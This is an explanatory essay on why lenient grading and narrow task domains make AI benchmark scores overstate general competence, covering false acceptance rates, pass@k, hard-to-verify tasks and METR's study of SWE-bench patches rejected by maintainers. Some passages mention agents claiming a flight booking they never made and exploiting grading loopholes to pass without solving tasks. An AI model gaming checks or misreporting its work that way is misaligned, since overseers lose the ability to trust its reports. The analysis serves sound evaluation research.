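# When lenient task domains make AI evaluations overstate general competence

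## From a benchmark score to a claim about competence

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades its outputs and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many developers run to compare results. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, pointed out that developers use these scores to guide training, that users choose models by them, and that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk.

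An item is one task or question together with the rule for grading it. The grader applies the rule and decides whether the output passes. It can be a program that compares the output with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person, or a second language model. Items that share a subject and a standard of success, such as bug fixing or essay writing, form a domain. The score is usually the share of items passed. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, an item is a short word problem plus the rule that the final answer must match the key exactly, and a program checks the match.

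The target standard is the one that the reader of a score cares about. It is nearly the same as the grader's rule for school arithmetic, but the two differ for much other work. For example, a bug fix can pass every test in the suite and still be something the software's maintainers would refuse to merge. Grading is lenient to the extent that it passes work that falls short of the target standard. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of substandard outputs that the grader passes, measures this leniency.

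### Three inferences

Readers can draw broad conclusions from a single benchmark score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported 87% on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. From the same score, one reader may conclude that the model reasons like a graduate student, another that it can write a research paper, and another that it is good enough for high-school homework. Reuel considered the claim of graduate-level reasoning much too broad, because the questions cover only three subjects and a multiple-choice format doesn't necessarily test reasoning at all.

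Moving from a benchmark score to a claim about general competence takes three inferences. The reader first infers from a pass that the work met the target standard. The reader then infers from good work on these items that the AI is skilled in the domain, including on questions outside the benchmark. Finally, the reader infers from skill in the tested domains that the AI is generally competent, meaning that it can do well across the whole range of work the claim covers.

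When a scoring rule is lenient, a pass is weak evidence of good work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet, an image-labelling contest. Each photograph had one official label, and a model scored a hit if that label was among its five guesses. A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture of a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks, though four of the guesses are absurd. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, though all five are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. The organisers allowed five guesses because an image can have several plausible labels, as about a fifth of them do by a later estimate. But the rule is still both too lenient and too strict, and we can't tell from the score alone which error is larger.

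Performance on a benchmark's items is poor evidence of competence in the wider domain when the items are unrepresentative. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that does well on them may not do well on problems with large, awkward numbers. Memorisation causes a similar problem. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial website. The top models are the ones that trained on the site. Their scores vary little between runs, but they reflect recall of particular solutions.

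If a benchmark leaves out the domains where a system does badly, its score doesn't support a claim of general competence, even if the grading is flawless and the items fairly sample the domains tested. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compared general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that supposedly holds everything in the world, but has arbitrary rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They argued that benchmarks are finite, specific and tied to a context, and so cannot stand for general ability. Finiteness alone is a weak objection, since pollsters manage well enough with a thousand people. But pollsters sample from a known population, and there is no agreed list of the domains that make up general competence from which to draw a fair sample.

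Following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such a chain to a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the conclusion even if the others are sound. Their own chain is slightly different, going from a benchmark's data to new data of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, then to the task in general. They require the metric to reflect real success only as a condition on that last step. When leniency is the worry, there is good reason to put grading first, because a wrongly recorded pass is carried into every later step as if it were correct.

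### Construct validity and the two threats to it

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct" for a hidden property that a test is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or reasoning ability. Construct validity is the degree to which test scores support claims about that property. Because validity depends on the claim, GSM8K scores can be good evidence about school mathematics but poor evidence about logical reasoning, which is roughly what Bean and colleagues concluded.

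Two things threaten construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the property it is meant to measure, as when an evaluation of "coding ability" asks only for short function completions and omits debugging, design and code review. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the property affects the scores. For example, many language models tend to choose answers in certain positions in a multiple-choice list, so they gain points when the right answer is in one of those positions. As the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, adding items does not fix this, because systematic bias does not average out as random error does. A benchmark with a lot of this variance can therefore produce highly consistent scores that are still misleading.

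A biased choice of domains is construct underrepresentation on a large scale. Lenient grading introduces construct-irrelevant variance when some systems are better than others at getting poor work past the grader, because their scores then partly reflect that skill. Strict grading also introduces it when a program rejects a correct answer over a stray unit or a missing bracket, because the score then reflects formatting as well as mathematics.

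Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to distinct properties. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If the properties were distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same score format agreed more closely than benchmarks that supposedly tested the same subject.

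Models that rank high in one domain tend to rank high in the others, so a few domains may be enough to support a general claim. The correlations alone cannot settle this, because one general ability, several related abilities or a shared format could each produce them. Desai and colleagues also excluded benchmarks that need human graders and tasks that take more than one exchange, to keep scoring automatic and limit computing costs. Their correlations therefore hold among single-exchange tasks that can be scored automatically, and whether they extend to other tasks is in dispute.

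### What 445 benchmarks do to support their claims

Bean and colleagues also made the broadest survey of how benchmark builders handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

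Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against an answer key for at least some items, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Language models judged outputs in 17.1%, and people rated them in 13.0%. Exact matching can be too lenient, because it passes lucky guesses and remembered answers, or too strict, because it fails right answers in an unexpected form. The latter is a real risk, since 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured output.

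The choice of items looks weaker, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took their items solely from whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

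The figures measure how often builders leave a step unsupported, not how often the step is false, because the reviewers did not regrade any model's output. The percentages are also rough. Most papers had one primary reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample mostly excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

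### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that broad language model benchmarks lack a theory of what capability is and how it produces right answers. They contrast these benchmarks with a program that detects a rare disease. Everybody agrees that such a program should catch the disease when it is present and raise few false alarms, and the choice of metric follows from that. Plain accuracy would be a bad choice, since a program that never diagnosed the disease would be right nearly every time. A broad benchmark has no comparable definition of success. A single question may call on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, and builders rarely spell out what a higher total means. On this view, a score is never a direct measurement of capability, and anyone who treats it as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of this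 kind.

The usual, mostly unstated assumption is that capability equals average success, with every question equally informative and every error random. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, instead estimates ability from which questions a test-taker passes as well as how many. Another family of models treats capability as a set of separate skills and allows for a test-taker who lacks the skills but answers correctly by luck or by a shortcut.

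Jo and Wilson applied four such accounts to seven small open models on eight language tasks, with several phrasings of each question. The models' order was generally the same under average accuracy and under item response theory, but the levels could differ. One model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with the easier questions. Estimates of "social reasoning" for the same models rose markedly when the researchers added world knowledge to the list of skills, because they could then attribute some failures to a lack of knowledge.

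Jo and Wilson respond to two objections. Some engineers regard benchmarks as rough tools for quick iteration, useful as long as they track a developer's sense of progress. Others care only whether scores predict what happens in deployment. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that an unstated theory does harm once people take a score out of its original setting and use it to support a claim about progress. That seems right, and their experiment, though small, is enough to show it. However, the experiment doesn't examine the grading. All four analyses start from a record of right and wrong answers, and if the grader passed bad work, a better theory of capability won't correct the errors in that record.

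### Ranking systems and stating a level

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. A developer checking whether this month's model beats last month's needs only their ranking, but a regulator or hospital deciding whether a system is good enough needs the score's absolute level to be meaningful.

A lenient grader can inflate scores without changing how systems rank, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose system A does acceptable work on 60 of 100 items and system B on 40, and the grader passes all the acceptable work and half of each system's failures. A scores 80 and B scores 70, so A still leads, but both scores are far too high and the gap has halved. The ranking can change if the grader is more lenient towards one system. If B's failures look more plausible and the grader passes four-fifths of them, while still passing half of A's, B scores 88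 and overtakes A.

On real benchmarks, the ranking of models has held up under at least one kind of stress that changed their scores. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 using the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed. Koyejo takes this only as proof that a ranking can survive such a drop, because training aimed at a particular benchmark can change the ranking too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of agents, which are systems that pair a model with software through which it can act. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1 for complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Reliability here means that a result would recur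 under similar conditions, so a grader that passes the same bad work every time does not lower it.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. Koyejo observes that a developer who misreads a ranking wastes a training run, whereas a system that wrongly passes a threshold usually harms people who had no part in the measurement.

### The argument in premises

The case that lenient and unrepresentative task domains make evaluations overstate general competence has six premises.

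1. In some domains, graders pass a material share of the work that fails the target standard.
2. Those graders do not reject good work often enough to cancel the error.
3. Evaluations draw most of their items from domains that are cheap to grade.
4. AI systems do better in those domains than in the ones that evaluations leave out.
5. Readers take the score as a level of general competence, and not merely as a way to rank systems.
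6. The record of passes and failures does not by itself reveal how much of the score comes from leniency or from the choice of domains.

It follows that readers of such scores overestimate general competence, and that more items of the same kind will not put them right.

Premises 1 and 2 concern grading, and premises 3 and 4 concern the choice of domains. Either pair is enough to inflate the score, unless the other pair's error lowers it. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but it determines the direction of the grading error. If a grader fails more good work than it passes bad work, the score understates what the system did. Premise 5 is a claim about people, and some evidence counts against its broadest form. In interviews that Koyejo cites, practitioners in product and policy work often judged benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, which suggests that at least some readers discount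 a score's level before using it.

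## Difficulty, leniency and ease of checking

People may call a benchmark easy because its tasks demand little ability, because its grading accepts poor work, or because good answers are simple to tell from bad ones. These properties affect a score in different ways, so each needs its own name. Difficulty is how able a test-taker must be to meet the target standard on an item. The false acceptance rate, f, measures leniency. Ease of checking is how quickly and reliably, and with how few resources, someone can judge an output against the target standard.

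Difficulty, leniency and ease of checking can each change while the other two stay the same. An easy sudoku and a hard one differ in difficulty, but a completed grid of either takes about a minute to check, and a careful checker never passes a wrong one. Suppose that two evaluations set the same bug to fix, one with three tests and the other with three hundred. The bug is equally difficult in both, and a maintainer would need the same time to review a fix, but the evaluation with three tests will pass more broken fixes. An answer key might cut the time needed to mark a competition mathematics problem from half an hour to a second, but it doesn't make the problem easier for the contestant or pass more wrong answers than a careful expert would.

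Difficulty is also easy to confuse with length. *VADE* (2026) describes a system for turning professional sources into tasks for AI agents. Its finance tasks with fewer than five scored requirements were easier than the rest, but adding requirements beyond five made little difference, and the pooled pass rate of six models stayed between 33% and 40%. A separate validity review could confirm that a task was sound but could not establish that it was hard. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, likewise lists difficulty and verifiability as separate requirements. It also warns against tasks that are hard only because the description withholds a fact the agent needed, since failures on those tasks are little evidence about ability.

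### The observed pass rate

*Good Benchmarks* requires a checking program that is almost certain to detect errors and to accept correct solutions. This means f should be close to 0 and the true acceptance rate s, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, should be close to 1, since both affect the score.

Let p be the true rate at which a system's work meets the target standard. Good work makes up a share p of the outputs, and the grader passes a fraction s of it. Bad work makes up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader passes a fraction f of that. The observed pass rate is the sum:

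p_obs = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If a system has p = 0.40 and its grader has s = 0.98, good work contributes 0.392 to the score. Bad work adds 0.300 under a lenient grader with f = 0.50, but only 0.030 under a stricter one with f = 0.05, so the same system scores 0.69 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Good work makes up 57% of the passes under the lenient grader and 93% under the stricter one.

Subtracting p from the score gives the overstatement:

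p_obs − p = f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p

The first term is the bad work the grader passes, and the second is the good work it rejects. A weak system produces more bad work for a lenient grader to pass, so its score is the most inflated. A strong system produces little bad work and a lot of good work, so rejections of good work can outnumber false passes and make the overstatement negative. The figures below keep s at 0.98.

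| True rate p | Score if f = 0.50 | Overstatement | Score if f = 0.05 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | +0.29 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.14 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

A grader that passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of failures overstates a system's true success rate p when p is below f / (f + 1 − s), and understates it when p is above that threshold. With s = 0.98, the threshold is about 0.71 when f = 0.05 and about 0.96 when f = 0.50. Even a grader that misses half of all failures therefore understates a system whose true success rate is above about 0.96.

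Leniency also shrinks the differences between systems' scores. The gap between two systems' scores is their true gap multiplied by s − f, so a true improvement of ten percentage points raises the score by 4.8 points when f = 0.50 and by 9.3 points when f = 0.05. If f equals s, every system gets the same score.

All of this assumes that f is the same for every system, which is doubtful because some errors are easier to catch than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models yield to users who insist on a position, shows this with logic puzzles. If a user insists that the Dane owns the dog, one clue may rule that out, or it may take several clues combined. Even within a single puzzle, some wrong answers can take much more work to refute than others. A grader that checks an answer against one clue at a time would catch only the errors that a single clue rules out.

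Stronger systems may well make more of the errors that are hard to catch. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models spanning three years of progress. The earliest models got so little right that even a well-built check could not have scored their attempts. If f rises as errors become subtler, the stronger system's score can be inflated more. With s at 0.98, a system with p = 0.20 and f = 0.10 gains about 8 points, while one with p = 0.60 and f = 0.50 gains about 19. The rule that weak systems gain most therefore assumes a fixed f. An evaluator who measured f on last year's model can't safely reuse it for this year's.

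### Where leniency comes from

A grading rule can set a standard lower than what the evaluation is meant to measure. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, discuss ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A summary can score highly while giving the wrong date, because ROUGE measures similar wording and doesn't test accuracy. A faster or more careful count wouldn't help, because the program already counts the words correctly and the fault is in the standard.

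In other cases the rule is right but the grader misses failures. Suppose the rule requires an agent to book a flight. A grader that reads only the agent's last message will pass an agent that claims a booking it never made, but one that checks the reservation database won't. El Filali and Bedar recommend grading such side effects directly for this reason. They also list loopholes that let agents pass without solving the intended problem. To tell a missed failure from a low standard, we can imagine a grader who applies the written rule without mistakes. If bad work would still pass, the rule sets too low a standard.

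Leniency can also come from the domain itself, when errors there do little harm or stay hidden. Someone who asks for ten slogans and uses one loses only a few seconds reading the other nine. A low standard suits that domain, and a grader applying it may make very few false acceptances. But a reader overstates a model's competence by treating its success at slogans as evidence of how well it handles drug dosages, where every answer needs to be right.

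Hidden errors are more troublesome, because even an expert in the domain may not notice them. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* describes language models as useful for feedback on writing, including a complex philosophical piece, and discusses whether this is evidence of skill at work that is hard to verify. It might not be, because although feedback that seems useful to a writer tends to improve the writing, the correlation could be weak. A writer who grades the feedback on reading it couldn't tell, since failures would show up only in how later readers respond to the revised piece.

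Finally, even if the grader judges every attempt correctly, failures may not lower the score, because some evaluations allow several tries and count only the best.

### Any of k tries, or all of k

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that every try succeeds, which they write pass^k, is p^k.

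El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 97%, but its chance of succeeding all three times is only 34.3%. With eight tries, these figures become more than 99.9% and about 6%. The same agent could therefore look almost perfect or almost useless, depending on which figure a chart shows.

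Whether the any-of-k rule is lenient depends on the target standard. El Filali and Bedar think it suits code generation or brainstorming, where a person can choose the best of several outputs. They recommend the all-of-k measure for an agent that acts alone on customers' bookings, where each failure affects a customer. If the target is eight correct bookings out of eight, about 94% of this agent's runs fall short, and the any-of-k rule passes nearly all of those.

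The rule also amplifies any leniency in the grader. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that the chance of at least one success can approach 1 with enough samples, but only with "oracle verification", meaning a checker that is never wrong. If a grader passes 5% of bad work, a system that cannot do the task at all scores 0.05 with one try, 0.34 (1 − 0.95^8) with eight tries, and 0.99 with a hundred. A false acceptance rate that is harmless in an ordinary evaluation can therefore account for an entire any-of-k score.

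Independence matters here too. If the 70% comes from an agent that always handles seven kinds of request and never handles the other three, both measures stay at 0.70 for any k. Most real systems probably fall in between, so an evaluator should run the repeated tries and count the outcomes instead of calculating the measures from an average.

### What makes work easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five properties that make a task verifiable:

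1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei drew up the list to explain which tasks AI developers can train models to do, not whether a score is accurate. Low noise matters most for evaluation because it is the only property that relates directly to f and s. A check can be fast, scalable and undisputed and still pass a lot of bad work. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties and that most lack the fifth, because they mark each item only right or wrong. The claim that these benchmarks have low noise looks too generous,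 since exact matching passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones.

Wei mainly compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of producing it. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) uses the same comparison and counts translation as laborious to verify, because the checker has to translate the passage too. But whether an evaluator can check a solution in practice depends on the total effort required. Retranslating one sentence is a lot of work relative to the original translation, but it takes only a minute. Reviewing a year-long engineering project may take a small fraction of the effort that went into it and still be more than an evaluator can manage.

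Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and test cases with ample coverage for a coding problem. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* calls a task ideally verifiable if a checker with the right extra information can confirm the answer efficiently, even though finding it may be hard. The paper compares this information to a certificate in the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly with the right hint. Without subjective disagreement, the grades have one less source of noise, though the tests or the answer key may still be wrong.

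A task can be hard to check even when a less demanding check is easy. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will collapse under heavy traffic. A quick look tests the site against a low standard and doesn't reduce the work of judging it against a higher one.

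### Fuzzy tasks and the nine kinds of hard checking

Evaluators often call work that is hard to check "fuzzy". The LessWrong user rohuang, in *Benchmarking Real Work*, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved a known goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, use the word more narrowly, for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A lengthy audit against a precise rulebook is fuzzy only in rohuang's sense. This broader sense is more useful for asking what evaluations leave out, because the effort of checking a task can be enough to keep it off a benchmark.

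The broad sense does group together problems that need different solutions. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of methods for verifying model outputs, sorts benchmarks into easy to verify, such as those with unit tests, and hard to verify, which includes both creativity and subtle factual errors. With enough time, a researcher can check a fact, but more time won't make people agree on which story is more creative. Neely (2026), in *AI came for work that is easy to grade*, reports a better division from Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, who asks whether a machine can check the output and, separately, whether people agree on what counts as good. Poetry, for example, can be graded for form but not for quality.

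With the obstacles separated further, there are at least nine kinds of hard-to-verify task.

| Kind | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Confirming a figure buried in one of a million scanned documents | More labour |
| Slow | Finding out whether a new diet improves health | Waiting |
| Unsafe | Testing a drug that may kill the patient | A safer test that predicts the real one |
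| Noisy | Judging a company culture document by later profits | Many repetitions |
| Unbounded | Showing that a program resists every possible attack | A proof that covers all cases |
| Underspecified | "Tidy up this project" | A fuller brief |
| Contested | Choosing the better of two poems | A decision about whose taste counts |
| Misjudged | Research that persuades experts for the wrong reasons | A method that avoids the shared bias |
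| Unresolved | Deciding whether a research agenda was the right one | Possibly nothing |

In the first five kinds of task, the goal can be clear, but it is hard to tell whether the work achieved it. An underspecified task has no settled goal until someone writes a better brief, and a contested task has several. Misjudged and unresolved tasks can have either problem. For instance, someone may know exactly what they want from a safety argument and still be unable to recognise a bad one.

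Choosing a different measure can change what makes a task hard to check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that a company culture document is hard to judge directly, but an evaluator could measure its effect on profit. That replaces an unclear goal with a noisy outcome. The note also describes a trade-off between directness and safety. The most informative test of a drug is to give it to patients, while safer tests, such as experiments in a petri dish, may not track what happens in people. A developer of superintelligent AI can't test an alignment method directly at all if a failed test would be a catastrophe. Using a proxy makes the check easier and safer, but may also make it more lenient.

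### Six cases

A formal proof comes closest to combining great difficulty with easy, strict checking. Lean, a proof-checking program, checks each step mechanically, whether the theorem is a classroom exercise or a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades. Against the standard "this statement follows from the axioms", f is practically zero. But someone must first translate the theorem into Lean's language, and if the formal statement is weaker than the one mathematicians had in mind, a valid proof of it passes without meeting their standard.

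Code with thin tests is just as easy to grade. A computer can run three tests in a second and nobody disputes the result, so the check scales well. But it is a noisy measure of quality, and a pass or fail result does little to rank one fix above another. The bug may still be very hard to fix properly. The tests don't show whether the fix handles other inputs or whether a maintainer would accept it, and finding out takes a longer test suite or a reviewer's time.

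Multiple-choice questions are even easier to check, but how lenient they are depends on what the score is meant to measure. The grading makes no errors if the score measures choosing the right letter, but if it is meant to measure working out the answer, a blind guess among four options passes a quarter of the time, so f is at least 0.25 for such guesses. A model that can work out 40% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.55. If it can rule out two wrong options on the questions it can't solve, f rises to 0.50 and the score to 0.70. Hard questions don't prevent this inflation, and the weakest models gain the most from it.

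How hard marketing copy is to write and check depends on the standard. Almost any current model can write copy that a reader finds acceptable, and a quick reading is enough to check it. Writing copy that outsells the existing version is much harder. Andreas Stuhlmueller, in a talk on getting AI systems to answer open-ended questions, contrasts open-ended thinking with tasks such as persuading someone to buy a book, where one can look at the result. But a single sale is weak evidence about the copy. If 2% of readers normally buy, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes roughly 80,000 readers for each version under the usual statistical conventions. Replacing that trial with a judge's impression makes checking easier, but it passes persuasive-sounding copy whether or not it sells.

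A strategy memo is harder to judge because its results may be slow and noisy and the task underspecified. Judging it gets easier after six months, when some of its predictions will have come true and others won't. But the company followed only one plan, so nobody learns what the alternatives would have produced. Putting more effort into grading doesn't guarantee strictness. A panel of executives can spend a day on a memo and approve it because it recommends what they already wanted to do.

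A forecast has a clear goal and is easy to grade once the event has happened, although that may take years. The task is lenient because a baseless forecast can be right by luck. Suppose an evaluation is meant to measure how often forecasts are well founded, and that well-founded forecasts pick the right side of a yes-or-no question 70% of the time while baseless ones do so 50% of the time, so s = 0.70 and f = 0.50. A forecaster whose forecasts are well founded 40% of the time scores 0.58, and one whose forecasts are all baseless scores 0.50. It takes several hundred questions to distinguish them reliably, even though the grades are undisputed.

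Expensive checks can instead understate an AI's success rate. Wei gives a diet of only bison and broccoli as an example of an idea that is easy to state and slow to verify. In a conventional clinical trial, a useless treatment has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, and an effective one has about an 80% chance. If 40% of the diets an AI proposed really worked, it would score 0.34 after years of costly trials. An AI with the same true success rate at fixing bugs would score 0.69 within seconds on tests that passed half of its bad fixes and 98% of its good ones.

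## The same work graded by a loose and a strict standard

An evaluator can measure a grader's leniency by grading the same batch of outputs twice, once by the benchmark's rule and once by the target standard. Because the outputs are the same, any change in the pass rate comes from the grading. Comparing scores on two different benchmarks wouldn't isolate leniency, because the stricter benchmark's tasks might also be harder.

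Strict grading is expensive, so researchers often regrade only the work that passed. That gives them the share of passes that were bad, which isn't f. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs pass a test suite and an expert rejects 20 of those 50. Two-fifths of the passes were bad. But if the 50 outputs that failed were all bad too, then f, the share of bad outputs that passed, is 20 out of 70, or 0.29. To get f from such a study, we also need to know how many outputs failed and how many of those were bad.

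### Software tests and maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and the grader runs unit tests on the patch. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how many passing patches the projects' maintainers would merge. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the whole benchmark.

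The patches came from runs that the research organisation Epoch AI had done with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches as pull requests, the form in which developers propose changes to a project. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same benchmark, all of which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the original fix.

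Some conditions favoured the AI. METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But the maintainers had to judge old versions of their projects without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had once been good enough to merge. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so details on which maintainers differ probably explain many of the rejections. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they accepted its patches half as often as the human ones.

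After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Among the three projects, the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

METR doesn't report f, but we can calculate it from its two gaps. Dividing by 0.68 raised the average merge rate by 10.7 points, so the unadjusted rate must have been about 23%, and the test pass rate about 58%. Of every 100 patches, maintainers rejected 77, and the tests passed 35 of those, so f is about 0.45 if the standard is "this maintainer would merge it". Adjusting for maintainers who turn down acceptable work leaves 67 substandard patches, of which 24 passed, so f falls to about 0.36.

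These estimates assume that the tests never failed a patch worth merging. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those issues. If that rate held throughout, s would be about 0.93, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and the sample is too small to rule out a much lower figure. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an item whose tests reject many valid solutions because they require a function with a specific name.

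The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points and one of 81% would widen it to about 30, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. As a further check, METR counted a patch as successful if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores.

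### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. How lenient the tests look depends on which of these problems matter to the reader. Someone who wants a script to work once may not care about conventions, in which case f is lower than 0.45 for them.

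The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed more often still, with 60 patches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 51, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. So f depends on the model as well as the tests. It rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, as we would expect if stronger systems make mistakes that are harder for tests to catch.

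It is much less clear whether test scores also exaggerate the pace of progress. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. It drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence of a slower trend weak, which seems about right for a trend line through five models.

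METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. A gap of some tens of percentage points in the pass rate can thus become a sixfold gap in the horizon. SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, so both figures involve some extrapolation. METR trusts the finding that tests overstate the horizon but not any conclusion about how fast it is growing.

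METR limits its claim in several ways. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The study covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Its newest model came out in late 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models. Maintainers' standards could also change as AI writes and reviews more of the code.

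### Eighteen tasks and two target standards

METR had tried a smaller version of this comparison in August 2025 for its *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

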